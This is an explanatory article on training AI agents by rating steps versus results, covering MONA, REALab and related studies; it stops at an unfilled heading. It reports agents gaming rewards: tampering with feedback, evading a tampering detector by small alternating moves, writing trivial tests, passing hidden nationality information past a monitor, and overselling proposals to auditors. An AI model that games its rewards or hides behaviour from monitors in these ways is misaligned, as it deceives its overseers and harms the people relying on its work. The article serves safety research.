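# Supervising an AI agent's steps or its results: the safety gained and the competence lost

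## Rating steps, rating results, and how far credit travels

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in a sequence of steps, each of which can depend on what came before. Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training one. Under outcome supervision, the developer scores the end result, and training favours whatever steps led to a high score. Under process supervision, a supervisor rates the individual steps. The supervisor may be a person, a person with AI help, or another trained model.

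Whether developers rate an agent's steps or its results matters for safety because an agent can earn a high score for its result in ways nobody wanted, some of which take several steps to set up. Rating the steps might remove the reward for that setup. It might also produce an agent whose steps all look sensible but whose work is bad, which would give its developer a reason to go back to rating results. Researchers disagree about how much step ratings improve safety and how much they reduce competence. Some of the confusion arises because "process supervision" refers to training methods with quite different effects.

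### Agents, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward (a single number) and ends up in a new situation. The developer partly decides how big a step is. It can be a line of a mathematical solution, a chatbot's whole reply, or one request to a website. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes one of the main methods in this debate, defines a step as ending wherever the agent gets a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could act on.

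The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a slightly more general form:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, a reward at the end counts as much as a reward now. When γ = 0, only the present step's reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". Developers usually want γ at or near 1 because a good plan often means accepting a little less reward now for a lot more later.

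OpenAI's tutorial *Intro to Policy Optimization* derives the standard method for using the return to change what the agent does. The agent attempts the task many times. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes each action more or less likely according to the sum of the rewards that came after it, usually minus a baseline. With the baseline, an action becomes more likely only if things went better than expected. The algorithm ignores rewards from before the action, because the action cannot have caused them. Training can therefore strongly reinforce an early step that earned no reward itself if large rewards came later, which is how a chess program can learn to sacrifice its queen.

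This recipe doesn't check that the rewards track what the developer wants. When they don't, the result is reward hacking (also called gaming), which is behaviour that scores well on the training measure but is not what the designers wanted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a developer who rewards a chess program for taking pieces may get a program that takes pieces and loses the game. This is awkward for process supervision, because the textbook advises rewarding only the win, so that the reward conveys what to achieve and not how. That is good advice for chess because the winner is always clear.

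Farquhar and colleagues consider other tasks, where the measure of success is faulty, and distinguish two ways an agent can game it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe and they rate the reply highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return.

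Apart from safety, another reason to rate steps is credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserved a reward that arrives only at the end. Several common methods give the same credit to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, finds this crude but workable for short outputs. It is less suited to agents, whose tasks run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed task of that length, a wrong move at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct moves after it.

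Step ratings give the algorithm feedback much sooner than result ratings do, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two problems with them: the labels are expensive, and a scoring model that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach an agent to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

Rating steps also requires steps small enough for somebody to rate. "Review the literature on this drug" is too big, so developers usually split such a task into subtasks (frame the question, find the studies, judge each study, combine the findings) until each one makes sense by itself. This is hard for some work, such as designing computer chip layouts, an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). A developer can score a finished layout by its power consumption and area without knowing why it works, whereas rating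 the design steps takes detailed expert knowledge.

### What "process supervision" leaves open

Uesato and colleagues, who ran the first broad experimental comparison of the two approaches on a language task, defined them by whether supervision applies to the final result or to each step of the reasoning, including the last. This definition doesn't specify what the rater may know when rating a step, or how far credit travels from one step to another. People who use the same phrase can differ on both points. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, recounts misunderstanding what the writer Holden Karnofsky meant by "process-based supervision", and needing many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out.

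A rater can judge a step by examining it or by looking at what came of it. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who rates intermediate steps may really be deferring to the results. Their annotators saw the math problem, a correct reference solution and the model's complete solution, and marked the first major mistake, so they could see where each step had led. This does little harm in school arithmetic, but it matters much more when the agent can influence how the result looks to the rater.

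The same study used two kinds of scoring model, both of which scored every step. The process reward model learned from the annotators' labels, which recorded whether the solution was correct so far. The outcome reward model learned only from whether the final answer was right. A developer who saw only the scores might say that both models rate steps, even though one learned only from results. Some developers do without annotators by having a model continue many times from a given step and rating the step by how often the attempts succeed.

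In the safety argument, "approval" means the supervisor's rating of a step by its expected usefulness, given without observing what the step led to. The ratings described above therefore don't count as approval.

The remaining choice is the credit horizon, which is how many later steps' rewards count towards reinforcing a given step. Myopic training has a credit horizon of one step, so only a step's own rating affects whether it is reinforced. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all rewards up to the end of the task. Researchers have used both approaches with similar step ratings. Uesato and colleagues gave steps no credit for the ratings of later ones when they trained against their process reward model. They had the agent propose 96 candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest score before continuing to the next.

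In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also began with a process reward model, which they trained on a large set of human judgements about the steps of mathematical solutions. They then credited each step with the sum of the ratings from that step on, as reinforcement learning normally does. Preliminary thinking scored well and wrong steps in the solution scored badly, so the agent learned to write the thinking and leave out the solution. Training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the agent averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

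The second version differed only in how it combined ratings, counting the lowest later rating instead of the sum. The agent now reached 49.3%, though it began to game the ratings in another way at update 270. Both versions look ahead to the end of the solution, so this is not a test of short-sighted training. It does show that a developer can get a very different agent by changing how credit moves between steps, without changing the scoring model.

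An agent with a credit horizon of one step can still act with the future in mind. In a blog post on their method, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. The supervisor can rate highly the steps that seem useful for later, or the training algorithm can pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the second source, but the first is easier to control because it rewards only what the supervisor thought would help. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only the supervisor's foresight.

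With the three choices apart, five familiar schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Object of the rating | What the rater may know | How far credit travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final result only | The whole task | The result | Back to every step |
| Human step ratings with full credit | Each step | The step and what came before; sometimes the whole attempt | Back from every later rating |
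| Step ratings computed from the success of later attempts | Each step | The results of attempts that continue from the step | The developer's choice, but results are already in the rating |
| Human ratings of single chatbot replies | One reply | The conversation up to and including the reply | No further than the reply |
| MONA | Each step | The step and its likely usefulness, not what it led to | No further than the step |

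As the chatbot row shows, the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences is already short-sighted from one turn to the next, because people rate a reply without waiting to see what the user does with it. Each reply is both a step and the whole task, so how far credit should travel only becomes a pressing question once developers train systems on long chains of actions.

### A research agent chooses its sources

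A small example with invented numbers shows how much the credit horizon matters. Suppose an agent has to report on a disputed question, such as whether a drug works. In step 1 it chooses its sources, and a supervisor rates the choice. In step 2 it writes the report, and the supervisor scores it. The agent has three options in step 1.

Representative sources are a fair sample of the evidence. The supervisor likes this choice, but the evidence is mixed, so the report is too. Selective sources look a little narrow because they all support the same conclusion, but they lead to a confident, tidy report that gets full marks and is mostly wrong. The supervisor gives the archive a middling rating because it is unfamiliar, but it holds the records that settle the question.

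| Sources | Rating of the choice | Score of the report | Total | True quality | Total if the report score equalled true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Selective | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar archive | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training on the total picks the selective sources, which score 1.7, against 1.5 for the archive and 1.4 for the representative sources. This is multi-step gaming because it needs both steps. The supervisor rates the representative sources highest at step 1, so choosing selective ones gains the agent nothing by itself, and the agent cannot get full marks for its report from a fair sample. Selective sources lower the step 1 rating by 0.1 compared with representative ones, but raise the report score by 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues object more generally that step ratings with full credit favour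 a process that looks good *and* leads to a high final score, which still allows a good deal of gaming.

In this case the step ratings do harm. If only the report were rewarded, the selective sources and the archive would both score 1.0, and training would favour neither. Adding the rating of step 1 makes training favour the selective sources, because the supervisor finds them more familiar than the archive.

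For step 1, short-sighted training compares only the ratings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. It picks the representative sources, and the true quality of the report is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Nobody has to discover that the selective report is bad, because the full marks the supervisor would still give it no longer affect the choice of sources. This protection depends on the supervisor rating step 1 without looking ahead at actual reports. If the rating were the average score of reports from each set of sources, the representative sources would come last, at 0.6, even with a credit horizon of one step.

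Now suppose the report score equals true quality. The selective report's score drops to 0.2, and training on the total picks the archive, which produces the best report available and totals 1.5, against 1.4 and 0.9 for the other two options. Short-sighted training still picks the representative sources, because the ratings of step 1 have not changed. However good the archive's reports turn out to be, short-sighted training will choose the archive only if the supervisor comes to rate it above 0.8 in advance.

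Neither method is better in general. Short-sighted training produces 0.4 more true quality than training on the total when the score is faulty, and 0.4 less when it is sound. A developer who cares only about average quality should train on the total if they think the score is more likely to be sound than faulty. A developer who fears a misleading report more than a mediocre one would want better odds than that. Uesato and colleagues reach a similar rule of thumb, which is to supervise results where they can be measured reliably and completely, and to supervise the process otherwise.

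Discounting later rewards as a compromise works badly in this example. With the faulty score, the selective sources overtake the representative ones once γ exceeds 0.25. With the sound score, the archive overtakes them only once γ exceeds 0.75. A developer who chose γ = 0.5 would therefore get the selective sources if the score was faulty and miss the archive if it was sound. Different numbers would move these thresholds and might close the gap between them.

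## The case that supervising steps keeps agents from gaming results

The research agent that chose selective sources did so because the score for its report was faulty. Proponents of supervising steps expect faulty scores in much of the work people will want from capable agents, and they expect agents to get better at exploiting them. Pieces of their argument appear in a decade of papers, blog posts and comment threads. Put together, it has five premises:

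1. Every measure of results that a developer can afford is a proxy, a stand-in for what the developer really wants.
2. Training on results over many steps searches for whatever raises the proxy, including ways of gaming it.
3. Once agents are capable enough, supervisors will fail to notice some of the gaming.
4. If no credit flows back from results to earlier steps, training does not reinforce the steps that set up such gaming.
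5. Gaming that fits inside one step is easier to catch and does less harm.

If all five hold, short-sighted training on step ratings removes the pressure towards the most dangerous gaming without the developer having to find it first. This is its main advantage, because a penalty works only on behaviour that somebody has noticed. One of MONA's developers said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the supervisor's feedback still rewards good long-term plans, but not plans that people don't understand, which include potential reward hacking.

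The argument concerns a gradual process that Byrnes describes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. An agent occasionally does something slightly manipulative, or acquires a little more money or influence than it should, and nobody notices. This helps with the task, so training reinforces it, and over time the agent does such things more boldly and hides them better. The argument doesn't cover an agent that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its developers at the first good opportunity, which Byrnes considers a separate and much harder problem.

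### An assistant that changes its users

An agent can game its results by tampering, which means interfering with whatever produces or delivers its rewards. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant could raise satisfaction by being more useful, but it could also get the user hooked on addictive games, because someone with predictable wants is easier to please. The ratings would go up even though the user might never have agreed to this at the start.

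Suppose the assistant recommends the first game in March, and by June the user is happy with nearly everything. Training on total satisfaction credits the March recommendation with all the high ratings that came after it. If training instead credits each recommendation only with the user's rating of it, the June ratings are still inflated, but they reinforce only what the assistant did in June.

Uesato and colleagues, who make this argument in their 2022 study of math problems, admit that step ratings don't directly prevent an assistant from changing its users' preferences. It may still change them by accident, or because users like each recommendation when they see it. But training no longer selects recommendations for their effect on later ratings.

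A developer could instead keep training on total satisfaction and penalise manipulation whenever somebody finds it. Uesato and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced what its users want. Recommendations that each look harmless can have a large effect together. The developer would probably fix the most visible problems and leave the incentive to manipulate in place.

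### Rating actions instead of consequences

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it predicts a human overseer would rate highest after long thought. The agent only has to predict the rating, even if the overseer cares about the distant future.

Christiano expected mistakes in rating an agent's actions to have milder consequences than mistakes in specifying its goal. Careless ratings produce a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong goal may conceal the error, since a correction would interfere with that goal.

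Rating each step by the supervisor's approval does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with the ratings. Suppose the supervisor would rate honest work 1 and pressing a certain button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. The agent then receives 1 for honest work and 10 for pressing the button. Training with a credit horizon of one step would still teach it to press the button, because the action and the corrupted rating belong to the same step.

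*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor how good the other would be. Training uses only the supervisor's answer.

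If the agent presses the button a fifth of the time, this adds an average of 2 to the rating of every question. Honest work then averages 3 and pressing the button averages 2. Honest work rates 1 higher however often the agent presses the button.

The agent receives the rating δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's approval of the questioned action k in situation s, and c is the corruption caused by the action the agent took. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, c has the same average for every k and does not affect how the actions' average ratings compare.

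The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all ratings equally. If the assistant has hooked a user on games, the user would rate further games more highly, but probably not a reminder to call the dentist. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this assistant, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out many realistic kinds of corruption.

### Apples and movable blocks

REALab is a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. An agent collects apples and receives feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two blocks. The agent can change this number by pushing or throwing the blocks.

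In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed threshold. They tested approval with two standard learning algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradient, which directly makes actions more or less likely.

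| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| True rewards, delivered through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

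Short-sighted training on approval greatly reduced tampering even without decoupling. The agents with plain approval tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. One agent threw the block, received a high rating and went back to work. The agents did not create chances to tamper, which is what the argument predicts when no credit flows back from later steps. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradient, it lowered the rate to 6%, the same as for the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

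The penalty row is the most worrying. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent not used in its training. When they used the detector to penalise an agent during training, the agent eventually learned to evade it by alternating between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, the agent tampered without setting off the detector. This supports the premise that supervisors will miss some gaming, although a fixed detector is easier to evade than a person who can revise the rules.

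The experiment's conditions favoured approval. The ratings came from a network already trained on the task with the true rewards, so it had a good estimate of each action's long-term value. A human supervising a new task would know much less. The agents also needed only small movements to collect apples. Uesato and colleagues warn that short-sighted training may protect less, or more, when single actions have a different scope.

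### Small steps or short credit

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, brought Christiano's idea to a wider audience in 2022. Their *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* calls process supervision "safety by construction". It argues that proxies don't fully distinguish what seems good from what is good, so as agents improve, they will eventually raise their scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work.

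Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, and training each part on how well it does its own job. People should be able to say what each part is for and why they expect it to work. This limits how much unexplained computation happens in any one place, and so how much knowledge or planning an AI system could contain without its developers being aware of it. Ought is concerned about a system containing something like whole new branches of science hidden from its developers, which is harder with little computation and memory.

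Having separate parts doesn't by itself mean that a system's steps are supervised. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusts all its components together to maximise reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way people can understand.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) uses Ought's term but gives a different reason for the safety. It describes an AI that is asked to produce a plan that looks good to humans, and whose reward doesn't depend on how well the plan works. To get a higher reward dishonestly, the AI would have to manipulate the process of a person reading a plan, which is fairly simple compared with everything an AI could manipulate in the outside world to make a result look good.

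Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, extends this to an agent that acts. The agent thinks about what to do next, does it and repeats. Most steps go ahead and have no effect on training. Occasionally, and at random, the supervisor stops the agent before a step, has it generate several alternatives and questions it closely about its reasoning. The supervisor then trains the agent towards the alternative the supervisor judges best, without knowing how any of them would turn out.

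In Byrnes's more detailed reconstruction, the agent thinks in isolation, without internet access or contact with people, though it may use a stored copy of the web. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. If the supervisor audits the proposal, training changes only the thinking that led to it and treats everything earlier as fixed. Karnofsky at first insisted that the idea was "not at all about boxing", the usual word for isolating an AI, but later accepted Byrnes's summary.

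Ought's version therefore limits unexplained computation, while Karnofsky's limits where credit flows. An agent could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email. Karnofsky's version allows this if the agent was isolated for those five hours. Under Ought's, it defeats the purpose, because nobody knows what the computation was for.

A system with readable parts can still be trained on its results. A search engine might have one part that judges whether an author is an expert and another that judges whether a page answers the question, while its developer uses people's ratings of the search results to decide how much weight each part gets. Ought gives a similar design as an example of a system between process and outcome supervision. Everyone can still see what the parts do, but the ratings can push the system towards whatever pleases users.

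So evidence against one version may not count against the other. If hard tasks can't be divided into parts that people understand, Ought's plan fails, but a supervisor may still be able to audit proposals. If isolation fails, or auditors learn how earlier proposals turned out and let that affect their ratings, Karnofsky's protection weakens, however small the parts are. A developer could use both versions at once but would have to accept the limits of both.

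### Work whose results arrive too late

Ought also makes an argument that doesn't depend on gaming. For many important tasks, results are too expensive to collect or don't exist yet. A developer who wants to score forecasts of a vaccine's effects over 30 years would have to wait 30 years. Policy advice, long-term planning and research on AI safety have the same problem, and nobody can run such tasks thousands of times to see which attempts succeed.

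Results are much easier to collect for tasks such as keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations or finding new toxic molecules. If developers train only on results, AI will advance fastest at tasks with quick feedback, including some that few people want it to excel at. Ought hopes that step ratings would let AI also help with tasks whose results take longer to arrive. On this view, process supervision may produce more capable AI for those tasks, and any loss of competence applies mainly where results are available.

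People sometimes trust work before they see its results. Ought's examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, with no record from the time to check the answer against.

These examples work partly because their components had been tested separately. Engineers can test a telescope's parts on the ground, and the physics behind the dating of sediments has passed many other checks. It is less clear how to test the components of a 30-year policy forecast. A supervisor can rate its steps, but the ratings may reflect professional habit more than knowledge of what makes such forecasts accurate. Ought claims only that process supervision helps if people can reliably reduce long tasks to short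 ones. Step ratings are attractive when there is little result data, but without that data it is hard to check whether the ratings are any good.

Ought describes a possible compromise for an AI that gives business advice. A supervisor using AI tools picks the decisions that look sensible in advance, and predicted long-term results only break ties between decisions that look about equally good. This leaves some room for gaming the predictions, but only among decisions the supervisor already finds acceptable.

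### Hard cases for the argument

The first premise, that every practical measure is a proxy, looks false for some tasks. In the math problems Uesato and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number that a program can compare with the correct one. Under their rule of thumb, a developer should train on results in such cases.

Proponents can reply that an agent can tamper with even an exact measure before it reaches the training algorithm. In REALab, the apple count was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still tampered in 78% of episodes because it could move the blocks that delivered the count. Kumar and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally assumes secure feedback, and they expect that assumption to be unrealistic in many important applications, especially those that rely on human feedback.

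That reply defends the premise for agents that can tamper with their own feedback, but not for a math solver whose answer is checked by a separate program. Proponents can add that a developer may want more than a correct answer, since a student using the solver also needs a correct explanation. If only the answer matters and the agent can't tamper with the checker, the safety argument gives no reason to avoid training on results.

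Mathematics also gives weak support to the idea that training on results teaches agents to game them. An incorrect step usually makes the correct answer harder to reach, so training for higher scores mostly improves reasoning. Uesato and colleagues accept this and expect step ratings and result ratings to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. They argue that in other domains undesirable behaviour can directly raise the score, as when manipulating people increases the satisfaction they report.

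How much gaming to expect therefore depends on how much reward it brings compared with honest work. REALab is an extreme case, because the ordinary agent's returns were roughly 300 times as large as those of the agent with secure rewards. Most real tasks presumably fall between REALab and school arithmetic. The premise is more convincing as a warning that a search can end in gaming than as a prediction that every search will.

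The claim that single-step gaming is easier to catch and less harmful depends on what counts as a step. Byrnes gave Karnofsky the example of a company that asks an AI with unmonitored internet access to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Before proposing its first step, the AI hacks into a website and reads a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs. This improves the proposal, so the supervisor rates it highly and training reinforces the hacking. That happens without any credit passing between steps, because the hacking and the proposal are part of the same step.

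Karnofsky replied that the supervisor could prevent the AI from using a browser while it generates alternatives for an audit. Byrnes's reconstruction goes further by isolating the thinking before every step. Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step would also help, because it makes each request to the website a separate step that a supervisor could inspect and mark down.

Isolation doesn't stop the agent from gaming the audit itself. Byrnes expects training to favour proposals that look better than they are. The accompanying explanations may become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them. Karnofsky answers that a habit of overselling proposals isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. But this answer only addresses the risk of catastrophe. A hospital that acts on an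 oversold treatment plan could still do a lot of damage in one step, and whether supervisors can judge such proposals well enough is a separate dispute.

REALab offers some support for the claim about harm. The agents with plain approval still tampered sometimes, but they scored far higher than the agent that received ordinary rewards through the blocks. The experiment doesn't test whether single-step gaming is easier to catch, because its supervisor didn't try to catch any.

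## Short-sighted training with a far-sighted supervisor: the MONA method and its tests

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues tested approval on simple agents, with a supervisor that already knew the task well. Farquhar and colleagues tried the same combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted ratings on language models. Google DeepMind published their method, MONA, in January 2025, and they presented it that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

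Much research on gaming tries to make supervisors better at telling good behaviour from bad. MONA takes the supervisor's limits as given.

### Replacing later rewards with an estimate

Count the steps from the present one, so that s₁ is the agent's situation now, a₁ is the action it takes, and T is the number of steps left, including this one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximises

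r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … + γ^(T−1) r(s_T, a_T)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, γ is the discount rate, and E[…] is the average over the ways the rest of the task might go. This is the expected return, split into the reward now and the rewards later. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a single number:

r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁)

The immediate reward, r_I, is usually the same r as before. The approval, r_A, is the supervisor's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum does not include anything that actually happens in steps 2 to T.

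In practice one rating can cover both terms. Farquhar and colleagues suggest several sources for it, including a hand-written rule, a model trained on human preferences, an AI rater that works from written principles, and a research team that spends weeks on the likely effects of an action. The agent can also explain its action before the supervisor rates it, though that gives it more room to oversell. The rating must not depend on what the action really led to. (Computing approval from trial runs breaks this rule, with bad results.)

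MONA requires a small change to existing training code. After the agent has attempted some tasks, the developer splits each attempt into steps, adds the supervisor's approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual algorithm on the individual steps.

How well a MONA agent can perform depends on the approval, r_A. If r_A equals the return that the best possible policy would earn after this step, the agent is optimal. If r_A equals the return that a human expert would earn after this step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert.

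In both results, though, success is measured by the reward. A supervisor whose ratings perfectly predicted a faulty score would teach the agent to game that score, even with a credit horizon of one step. The supervisor's foresight makes the agent competent, but protection against such gaming depends on which outcomes the supervisor favors.

### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem (Theorem 3.1) about which things each kind of agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward in training by changing that thing. To find such incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. A control incentive exists wherever a chain of arrows leads from the action, through the thing, to a reward that counts in training.

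Under ordinary training, an action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the task. Every reward along the way counts towards the action, so the agent has a control incentive over all the later situations and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects what happens later, but later rewards don't count towards it, so the agent has a control incentive over only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

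The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from which rewards the formula includes. How useful the result is in practice depends on whether the diagram fits the training. The MONA diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval, so it doesn't fit training in which the supervisor sees how an action turned out before giving approval.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an incentive for the agent to win approval by misleading the supervisor. If the agent can convince a human rater that a useless step will lead to good results, training will reinforce that step. MONA was not designed to remove this incentive, and its developers recommend combining it with methods that help supervisors judge individual steps.

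Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways it still could. The steps that each look best to the supervisor might happen to add up to a multi-step reward hack. Or an agent might pick up goals of its own during training, then choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. They think the first is unlikely, because plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find without searching for them. They consider the second a reasonable concern and can't rule it out.

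### The same ratings with different credit

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which multi-step gaming would be easy to observe. In each setting's main experiment, they used the same feedback, including step ratings, for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was whether rewards from later steps reinforced earlier steps.

If step ratings were enough to prevent gaming, the ordinary agents should therefore have behaved well too.

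The first setting is test-driven development. A language model gets a short programming problem in plain English. In step 1 it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In step 2 it writes the program. The reward for step 2 is the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, less a small penalty for long code. A fixed language model rates step 1 by checking whether each test is valid and correct. The rater's instructions don't mention coverage, so the agent can satisfy them with ten correct tests that check very little.

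This represents work where nobody has an answer key and the developer relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues did have a key, since each of their 1,149 problems (649 for training and 500 for evaluation) came with 10 to 20 tests that played no part in the agents' rewards. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, ten times with each method.

Ordinary training led to a higher measured reward than MONA but a lower score on the held-out tests. The transcripts give an idea of how this difference developed. After 300 to 400 updates, both agents had stopped making most of the obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

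By about update 500, the ordinary agent was writing the same test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted a program that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that always return the same value.

### Why the short-sighted agent wrote good tests

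*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an AXRP interview with one of MONA's developers, discusses a puzzle in this result. A rater who checks only correctness would give full marks to ten copies of a trivial but correct test, so MONA would give the agent no incentive to write better tests.

Lindner offered two explanations. First, the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests at the start, and under MONA nothing pushes it to start writing them. Second, and in Lindner's view more important, the rater was a language model with some sense of what good tests look like, so it probably marked repetitive tests down a little regardless of its instructions. The team didn't run a version in which only correctness counted.

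Even a slight preference for varied tests could be enough under MONA, as an example with invented scores shows. The rating of the tests carried a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the rater gives ten copies of a trivial test 0.8 and a varied set 1, and the agent's programs pass all of the trivial tests but only 70% of the varied ones. Under ordinary training, trivial tests lower the agent's reward by 0.02 in step 1 but raise it by 0.3 in step 2. Under MONA, only the 0.02 difference affects the choice of tests, so training favours the varied set.

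So the supervisor had to rate the honest first step slightly higher, but didn't have to foresee the trick. Lindner expects that supervisors will usually prefer the honest step, because the preparations for multi-step gaming tend to look odd to anyone who knows the task. A supervisor will often rate a step with no apparent purpose below one that makes sense. Filan pointed out that if the preparations looked just as good as honest work, much would depend on what the model happened to try first.

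The agents could also game step 2 alone by writing a program that lists each tested input with its expected answer. They sometimes did, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, but the penalty for long code made this a losing strategy. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as an example of single-step gaming that is easy to fix. That is fair, though the fix depended on knowing what to look for.

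### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second setting, the agent can do better by using information that the developer has told it to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues generated loan applications and marked each one for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. They then reversed a random 30% of these labels and assigned nationalities to match the final labels exactly. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the final label 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it 100% of the time. The developer wants fair decisions and would prefer an agent that ignores nationality, even if it matches only 70% of the labels.

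In step 1 the agent summarises the application. A monitor, another fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads everything the agent writes and scores it from 0 to 10 for any mention or hint of nationality. The agent receives a penalty of up to 1. In step 2 the agent sees only its own summary and decides whether to accept the application. It gets 1 if the decision matches the label and loses 1 if it doesn't. Without nationality, the agent can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

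Over five runs with each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agents came close to a perfect score, which should be impossible without using nationality. Yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both methods.

To find out what the decisions depended on, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality in the applications, leaving the correct label the same. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly moved. The ordinary agents were getting information about nationality past the monitor in their summaries and relying on it in their decisions.

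Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this gaming took two coordinated steps, since the summaries alone might have led any reader to the same decisions. They gave the summaries to a copy of the model with no training on the task. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the agent. The gap then widened, which suggests that the agent was learning to write summaries that it could use better than the untrained copy could.

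In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's rating by mistake, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results barely changed, and the ordinary agent still used nationality while avoiding any mention of it. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The monitor's rating was the only approval in this setting, and it seems to have had little influence. The loan experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a far-sighted supervisor adds, though it is good evidence about the effect of cutting credit between steps.

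### Blocking the camera

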